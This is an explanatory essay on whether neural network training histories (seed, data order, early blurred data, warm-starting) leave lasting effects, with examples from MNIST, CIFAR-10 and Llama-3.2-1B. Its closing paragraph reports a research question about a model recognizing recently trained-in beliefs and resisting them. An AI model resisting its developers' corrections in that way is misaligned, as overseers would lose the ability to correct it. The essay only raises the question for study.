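Random sampling of a model's answers adds a separate source of variation. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a model's decision to refuse or comply changed between samples in 19.4% of cases at a common setting for randomness, and in 7.8% at the setting meant to remove it. The weights stayed the same, so none of this variation came from training. To isolate the effect of training, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the training seed and always took the model's most probable next word. Scores varied about twice as much between training runs as expected from sampling error alone. The paper measured accuracy, not safety, but the same method would work for misalignment.

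### Open questions in the data and their cost in use

Runs can differ on ordinary inputs as well as unusual ones. McCoy's networks disagreed on about 7% of ordinary pairs, even though those disagreements almost cancelled out in the total score. The evidence also partly supports a more reassuring reading, that runs learn the same thing wherever the training data determine the answer, and that a developer can reduce the remaining variation by adding examples that determine the answer in more cases. The two-weight network behaves this way, and the stable average scores in PolyPythias are what we would expect if this reading were right.

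The opposing reading is that the cases left open by the training data are the ones that matter. A hospital may buy a new camera, and a language model may receive requests that nobody anticipated. Hebbar and Hubinger's worry about the goals of factory systems is of the same kind. On this reading, showing that the data left a choice open would explain a failure without making it less serious.

The two readings share a mechanism but differ on how often open cases arise in use and how much harm they do. Stress tests can't settle this, because researchers choose the inputs to expose differences. It would be better to train dozens of networks from one recipe and test them on a random sample of inputs from actual use, split into two halves as in Jordan's experiment. If the best networks on one half were no better than average on the other, that would support the reassuring reading. If the same networks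 did better on both halves, or only some seeds caused serious harm, that would favour the worrying one.

Another test would add training examples that distinguish between two rules, then check whether the runs also agree on other kinds of unfamiliar input. Agreement would suggest that a few well-chosen examples can remove many differences between runs. D'Amour and colleagues' results with BERT-large give some reason to doubt this, because networks that did better than others on one language stress test often had no advantage on another. If the weak correlations between tests reflect separate choices that training leaves open, developers would have to find and settle each one.

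## Whether later training erases earlier history

Extra training examples can settle a choice that earlier training left open, but only if the network can still change. If later training is thorough enough, it might also remove any effect of how the run began. Page uses the ergodic theorem, a standard result from probability theory, to discuss when this must happen in any process with a history.

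### What the ergodic theorem requires

The theorem has three conditions. First, the process has a finite set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Second, the rules for moving between states never change. Third, the process can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. If all three hold, the process has only one long-run distribution of outcomes, whatever happened early on. Page concludes that anyone who says history matters in the long run has to show that one of the conditions fails.

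Two training histories can lead to the same distribution of networks even though any two networks drawn from it differ, so the theorem doesn't imply that two runs will ever agree. Similarly, two people who toss fair coins all day will both get heads about half the time, but their sequences won't become more alike.

The one-weight network breaks the third condition when it trains on C with noise of 0.01 per step. Between +1 and 0, the slope pushes the weight back towards +1 by up to 0.038 per step, so no series of coin tosses can take it from +1 to −1. With noise of 0.05 it could cross, and every run would eventually spend half its time near each minimum. But the quickest crossing from +1 takes about 50 identical tosses in a row, so a run of a million steps would almost certainly never cross. Page warns that when the wait is this long, the equilibrium becomes "a meaningless prediction".

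Real training technically meets the first condition, because a computer can store only finitely many values for each weight. It usually fails the second, because most recipes reduce the step size over time. If we cut the step size to a tenth in the one-weight network with noise of 0.05, the quickest crossing would need about 500 tosses to land the same way. We could restore the second condition by counting the step number as part of the state, but the third would then fail, because a run can never return to an earlier step number.

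The third condition can also fail because of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a first-layer ReLU unit outputs zero for every training image, all its slopes are zero, so without weight decay no later batch will change its weights.

### Histories that lead to the same odds

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, tested whether networks forget how their training began. They trained a small network on MNIST 500 times under each of three schedules. The first kept the step size and weight decay constant. The second started with four times that step size and halved it every 40 epochs, and the third did the same with weight decay. From epoch 81, the product of step size and weight decay was the same in all three.

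The three groups had nearly identical average errors from then on, including after Li and colleagues switched every run to a smaller step size without weight decay. They also compared how often runs under each schedule assigned each label to a given test image. The estimated differences shrank as they included more runs, as one would expect if the differences came only from sampling error.

Their explanation depends on normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal activity. In the networks they studied, doubling all the weights in a layer leaves the outputs unchanged but halves the slopes, so large weights change direction slowly. Weight decay shrinks the weights while noisy steps make them grow, and the two effects eventually balance. In the mathematical model, the influence of the weights' initial size fades by a factor of

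e^(−4ηλt)

after t steps, where η is the step size and λ the strength of weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, about 2% of it is left after 20,000 steps.

Li and colleagues conjecture that the distribution of the network's outputs settles over a similar timescale, proportional to 1/(ηλ). With the values above, 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps, but it rises to two million if the step size falls to 0.001. Developers usually stop training soon after the last reduction in step size, long before the network reaches a new equilibrium.

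The weights themselves still depend on their initial values after training. Averaging the weights of two networks from the same run improved test accuracy, but earlier researchers had found no such benefit for networks with different initial weights. Li and colleagues infer that normal training is too short for the weights to become independent of their starting point.

These results concern past step sizes and weight decay, not the order of the data. They depend on normalization and weight decay. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) likewise reports that normalization speeds up the approach to equilibrium. The effects of earlier training might last longer in a network trained without normalization or weight decay.

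### Two groups of digits in opposite orders

Mutlu (2026) tested such a recipe in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, a single-author preprint based on one small network and MNIST. The two networks in each pair of runs began with identical weights. One trained for ten epochs on the digits 0 to 4 and then for ten on 5 to 9, while the other took the groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same sequence.

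Mutlu included the shared stage because networks tend to forget earlier tasks. Without it, each network would be better at whichever group it had seen last, and the comparison would show little else. Mutlu also cleared the optimizer's stored momentum before this stage, so any remaining effect of the order had to be in the weights.

Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks got at least 97% of test images right and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 shared steps. He measured the difference between their representations as 1 minus the average CKA score of two layers, so zero means perfect agreement.

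| Experiment | When measured | Pairs | Difference in representations | Disagreement on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digit groups | When matched | 16 of 20 | 0.139 | 3.06% |
| Two digit groups | After 10,000 shared steps | 20 | 0.153 | 2.74% |
| Two digit groups, longer run | After 50,000 shared steps | 5 | 0.190 | 2.93% |
| Upright and rotated digits | When matched | 5 of 5 | 0.162 | 3.17% |

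The two networks disagreed on few test images, but on nearly as many as their error rates allowed. After 10,000 shared steps, they misclassified 1.40% and 1.52% of test images on average, so they could disagree on at most about 2.9%. They disagreed on 2.74%, which means they rarely gave the same wrong answer for the same image.

In the longer experiment, the difference in representations was no smaller after 50,000 shared steps, about 128 passes through the data, than after 10,000. It grew in four of the five pairs, but Mutlu doesn't claim a trend from so few.

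The experiment with rotated digits addresses the concern that the first two stages had no labels in common. One stage used upright digits and the other used the same digits rotated by 90 degrees, so both covered all ten labels. The representations still differed about as much as before.

Mutlu also checked whether one order had left the network with less information about the digits. He froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on the activity of its last hidden layer. With 500 examples of each digit, the two orders' accuracies were 0.09 points apart on average. With only 50 of each, networks that had started with 0 to 4 did 0.58 points better. The two orders therefore left the networks with much the same information, but a new classifier needed fewer examples to use it in networks that had started with 0 to 4.

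Part of the difference may come from ReLU units that get stuck at zero. LeakyReLU units can't get stuck in the same way, because they keep a small slope where ReLU units have none. In five pairs of networks with LeakyReLU units, the difference after 50,000 shared steps was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ReLU networks trained at the same step size. It was smaller in all five pairs, but the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.097).

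### The comparison that would isolate order

The paired networks remained apart after 50,000 shared steps, but these results don't yet show that the order of the digits kept them apart. Very small disturbances can also separate two runs permanently, as Kwok and colleagues found when they changed one initial weight. If two runs with the same digit order end up equally far apart after such a change, then reversing the order mattered only because it disturbed the run.

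Mutlu doesn't report the distance between runs that use the same order. An exact repeat would produce the same network, so measuring this distance requires a small change to the second run, such as a slightly different initial weight or a new shuffle of the batches within each stage.

Other evidence suggests that order had some effect. Summers and Dinneen's MNIST networks disagreed on only 0.56% of test images even when every source of randomness varied. But Summers and Dinneen used a different training recipe, and Mutlu's networks made enough errors that they could disagree more often.

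The results with new linear classifiers are more direct evidence. With 50 examples of each digit, and results averaged over five restarts of the new classifier, 15 of the 20 pairs favoured starting with 0 to 4. If order made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either order, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But Mutlu also tried three other sample sizes, and the differences at those were not significant.

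A better experiment would train many networks with each order, all from the same initial weights and each with its own small disturbance. It would then compare the average distance between networks with different orders to the average distance between networks with the same order:

effect of order = between-order distance − average within-order distance

If the between-order distance were 0.14 and the within-order distance 0.13, nearly all of the difference would have occurred without reversing the order. If the within-order distance were instead 0.02, order would account for most of the difference.

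For predictions, this subtraction has a simple meaning. Suppose every run labels a certain image either 4 or 9. A share p of the runs with one order choose 4, and a share q of the runs with the other order do. Two runs with different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the order. Subtracting the average of these two from the between-order figure leaves

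(p − q)²

If 70% of runs choose 4 under both orders, two runs differ 42% of the time even though the order has no effect. If 90% choose 4 under one order and 50% under the other, runs with different orders differ 50% of the time, and runs with the same order differ 34% of the time on average. The gap, 0.16, is the square of the difference between the shares, (0.9 − 0.5)². It is zero exactly when the order doesn't change the odds, which is also the subject of the ergodic theorem.

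To test whether an excess could be due to chance, the experimenter can repeatedly shuffle the order labels among the finished networks and recalculate the excess each time. Ten networks can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so five runs per order could never give a p-value below about 0.8%. Twenty or more runs per order would be much better. The experimenter should also repeat the test with several sets of initial weights and measure the excess at several points in the shared stage. If the excess fell to zero while networks trained in the same order still differed from one another, later training would have erased the effect of order without making the networks alike.

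Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) tested the effect of very short histories, with many repeats, in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*. They copied a network and trained the copies for a few steps on the same images but with different augmentation, then gave both copies the same kind of training on a second batch. If the second stage depended only on the predictions after the first, the gap between the copies' predictions could not grow. The gap did grow, and it grew more when momentum was higher. When they cleared the momentum before the second batch, the growth collapsed. A developer can therefore erase much of this short-term memory by resetting the optimizer. However, the experiment varied the content of the first stage rather than the order of the two stages.

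### Blurred photographs and critical periods

Other experiments have tested whether early training on poor data does lasting harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took the idea from research on animals. If a kitten can't see through one eye during a certain period after birth, its vision in that eye may never fully recover. They blurred CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained a network first on the blurred images and then on clear ones for another 160 epochs.

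When the blurred stage lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen only clear images, and in the worst case it made three times as many errors. Achille and colleagues also moved a blurred stage of 40 epochs to different points in training. It did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or none late in training. This experiment is closer to Page's sense of path dependence, because it changes only the timing of the blurred training.

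Networks recovered quickly from some early faults, such as upside-down images or swapped labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because blurred images teach the network that photographs have no fine detail, while noise teaches it nothing about photographs. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that critical periods occur even in networks whose layers only compute weighted sums.

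Later work found that much of the harm was reversible. In a short preprint, *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the experiment with a step size that began at 0.1 and shrank by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs of blurred images, the step size had fallen below 0.005, so the network had to learn from the clear images in very small steps. When Pawlak reset the step size to 0.1 at the start of the clear stage, the gap in accuracy almost disappeared. This is what we would expect if the falling step size had stopped later training from undoing the earlier training. But the falling step size can't be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant one.

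Early training can also have a lasting effect that average accuracy doesn't show. Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes early in training. The finished networks often mistook images from the other classes for the affected classes, even when overall accuracy remained high. Resetting the step size helped less with these errors.

### Starting from half the data

Warm-starting means continuing to train an existing network when new data arrive, instead of starting again from random weights. It is meant to save time, since much of the data is the same as before, but Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that it can make the result worse. They trained a network on half of their CIFAR-10 training images until it stopped improving, then continued on all of them. It fitted the training images as well as a network trained from scratch, but classified 51.7%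 of new images correctly, compared with 56.2% for the fresh network. With a different optimizer, Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. All four figures are low for CIFAR-10 because the experiments used neither data augmentation nor a changing step size.

Even a few epochs on the first half did some harm. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with a bowl-shaped loss, was not significantly harmed.

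Ash and Adams did find combinations of step size and batch size with which warm-started networks caught up. But these networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. They seemed to do well because later training had erased the effects of the first stage. Ash and Adams therefore proposed deliberately erasing some of those effects by multiplying every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adding a little noise. This closed the gap, and the network still learned faster than a fresh one.

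Warm-starting, like the basic blurring experiment, shows that history matters but doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the warm-started network trains more often on the first half of the images. Pawlak treats warm-starting as another kind of early deficit and found that resetting the step size removed the gap entirely.

Other remedies work less generally. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy by 10.9 points in warm-started networks and 10.1 points in fresh ones, so most of the gap between them remained. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that penalties on the weights closed the gap in most small networks but didn't help the larger VGG-16, for which partly resetting the weights worked well. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*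 (2026) reports that networks have less trouble adapting when the data change gradually.

### Traces of training order in activations

Later training can also leave a record of earlier training that has no visible effect on performance. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for such a record in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with made-up ones so that the model couldn't recognize the people from its earlier training. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on facts about one group after another.

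Afterwards they asked the model about each name and recorded its internal activity. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activity for the six groups lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. A linear classifier could distinguish names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names not used to fit it. When they mixed all the groups from the start, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. This control makes the study stronger evidence than Mutlu's that the difference comes from the order of training.

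A group's position on the line mostly reflects how recently the model trained on it. Training again on an old group moved that group to the recent end. Recency isn't the only influence, since training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 also moved it in that direction.

To see whether the trace would fade, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six groups mixed together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few epochs, and then stayed nearly level. They suggest that gradient descent does not push a model to remove a distinction that doesn't affect the loss. In the earlier two-weight network, training left the difference between a and b unchanged for the same reason. Weight decay can remove such differences, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained without it.

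A weaker trace did disappear in a second experiment, where every name appeared in both training stages but with different questions in each. Before mixed training, a classifier identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and afterward it did no better than chance.

After further fine-tuning, the model could also identify which of two training stages a name came from, with about 80% accuracy on names left out of that fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a model could use such information to recognize beliefs that developers had recently trained into it, and perhaps resist them. They haven't shown that a model uses this information without being trained to.
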